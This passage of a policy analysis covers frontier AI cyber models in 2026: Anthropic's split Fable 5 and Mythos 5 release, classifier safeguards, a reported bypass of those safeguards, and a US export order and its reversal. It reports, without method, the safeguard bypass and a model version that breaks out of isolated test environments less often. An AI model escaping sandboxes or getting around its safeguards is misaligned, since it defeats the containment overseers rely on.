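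Known attacks suggest that attackers exploit few of the flaws that are found. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, a number it credited to AI bug hunting, bringing its total for the year to over 4,000. Hackaday noted that only 26 Microsoft flaws were added to the US government's catalog of actively exploited flaws in that time. If the same share applied to the 4,866 open-source flaws, attackers would use about 30 of them. But the share could rise as AI makes exploits easier to write, and defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will use.

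Microsoft's example also shows that a company with enough staff can keep producing patches, though its customers still have to install them.

### Splitting a model into public and restricted versions

Anthropic did not keep this level of ability from the public for long. In early June, Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the company was expanding the program. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Fable 5 was the company's first public model of the Mythos class and came two months after Anthropic had considered the original too dangerous to release.

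The public version relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would reach only low-risk help. This made the public version less useful to honest users, especially security teams, because a request to look for vulnerabilities can come from a defender or an attacker.

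OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026 and reserved its strongest cyber functions for a small group. Withholding functions instead of the whole model lets far more people use it for ordinary work, but it also gives far more people a chance to get around the safeguards. Those safeguards matter because Astra broke into AISI's hardened network without them.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second program to form one with three tiers. The first is for work such as investigating break-ins and analyzing malware, and open-source maintainers can apply. The second adds authorized attacks on an organization's systems. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. All three include a Mythos model, so any qualified security team could now apply for access that had started with about 50 partners.

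This is a move toward position B, though with vetting. It fits the argument that defenders need what attackers will soon have, but Anthropic also earns money from wider use, and better safeguards gave it another reason to relax its restrictions. Meanwhile, the models kept improving. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the November version, which Anthropic says is better at finding vulnerabilities and breaks out of isolated test environments less often.

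OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel suggests a stricter option, in which a developer keeps a model to itself, runs it on important code and gives maintainers only the results. Attackers then have no customer accounts to steal, but defenders depend on the developer to search the code they use, and maintainers still have to make the repairs.

### The June order

The US government intervened three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a policy institute. But after the release, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

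The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. It later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all eight could produce the one exploit demonstration in the report.

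Tech Policy Press mentions a report, based on a single source, that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. If the group did gain access, that would be a more serious failure of restricted release than the bypass, because Mythos was the version that Anthropic gave only to chosen users.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license, effective immediately, before any foreign national could use either model. This applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of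 people". It argued that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new releases.

The order's legal basis was doubtful, partly because BIS had long told companies that remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet covered foreigners from every country. US law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

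The government began to ease the controls three days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

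### The terms of the reversal

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four:

- Government partners get earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
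- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. It blocks harmless coding requests more often too, and a weaker model answers those instead.

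It is hard to tell how much the government gained by shutting the models off. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals. It also says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, asking Anthropic for a better classifier might have been enough. But Sacks claims that Anthropic had already refused such a request, which, if true, would explain why officials issued an order.

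### A slope or a quick retreat

Parts of the episode look like an enforcement-need slope. Someone got around a company's limits on its own model, and officials imposed a broader limit, a ban on foreigners. Anthropic could not enforce the ban as written, so within hours it applied to everyone, though no one had voted for that or wanted it.

Companies could next have started checking every user's nationality, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested they might have to consider. Anyone using a chatbot would then have faced the kind of identity check that BIS wants for large rentals of computing power. The reversal removed the immediate need for these checks.

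The order's rule about foreigners lasted only 18 days, but the government stayed involved in deciding who gets the strongest models. After the reversal, Anthropic still coordinated with officials to widen access to Mythos 5. Since October, it and the government have together vetted each member of its least restricted tier. Another developer also limited a June launch to a small group at the government's request. Graylin and Rosenwasser's account suggests that this was OpenAI with GPT-5.6.

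Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime for American models. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concludes that the government rather than the companies will now decide which models are too dangerous.

The failed safeguard explains only part of this. Compliance Week counts three mechanisms that together gave the government control over releases within a month. The first was an executive order that planned a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a release. President Trump signed it on 2 June, a week before Fable came out, so the bypass can't have caused it. The bypass better explains why the government went from a voluntary review to a compulsory order ten days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the executive order had specifically disclaimed mandatory licensing.

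Politics may also have influenced the order. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. If the danger had been the only reason for the order, officials should have planned to control those models too.

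### Allies cut off and rivals promoted

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that if attackers use the strongest models, access to comparable ones becomes part of a country's cyber defense. The US had shown that it could withdraw that access in a day. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

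The immediate loss to allied defenders was probably small. They had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, and its safeguards blocked many requests to find vulnerabilities. Few organizations had Mythos 5, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. But the approval of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to some American organizations, and Anthropic was still seeking wider access for partners abroad when the controls ended. So allies couldn't count on getting the most capable defensive tool back as soon as American companies did.

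*Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, from keepingpacenews, describes an open letter in which security leaders warned that the restriction also weakened American defenders and did little to constrain adversaries. They argued that other models, including a Chinese one, already had similar abilities.

Developers of open-weight models took advantage of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, write that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders. A Japanese developer promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. CEPA also writes that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers.

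Z.ai must have been training GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, so the order can't be the reason the model exists, though it may have helped to sell it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among its top models. That growth began in late 2024, long before the order. They would need figures from just before and just after the order to show that it led customers to switch.

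The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were one, so a single letter could cut off access to Fable worldwide within hours. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded has no such chokepoint.

*Sovereign by necessity?* therefore recommends open-weight models as one form of insurance for allied governments, along with guarantees of access, shared regional computing power and better basic security. It compares the problem to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the US, because Washington could have denied it GPS in a crisis. A frontier AI model is harder to duplicate, since the cost of training one at least doubles each year and the US and China control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power. A hospital in an allied country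 could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody else could switch it off, but the model would be somewhat weaker and the hospital would depend on China to keep releasing new ones.
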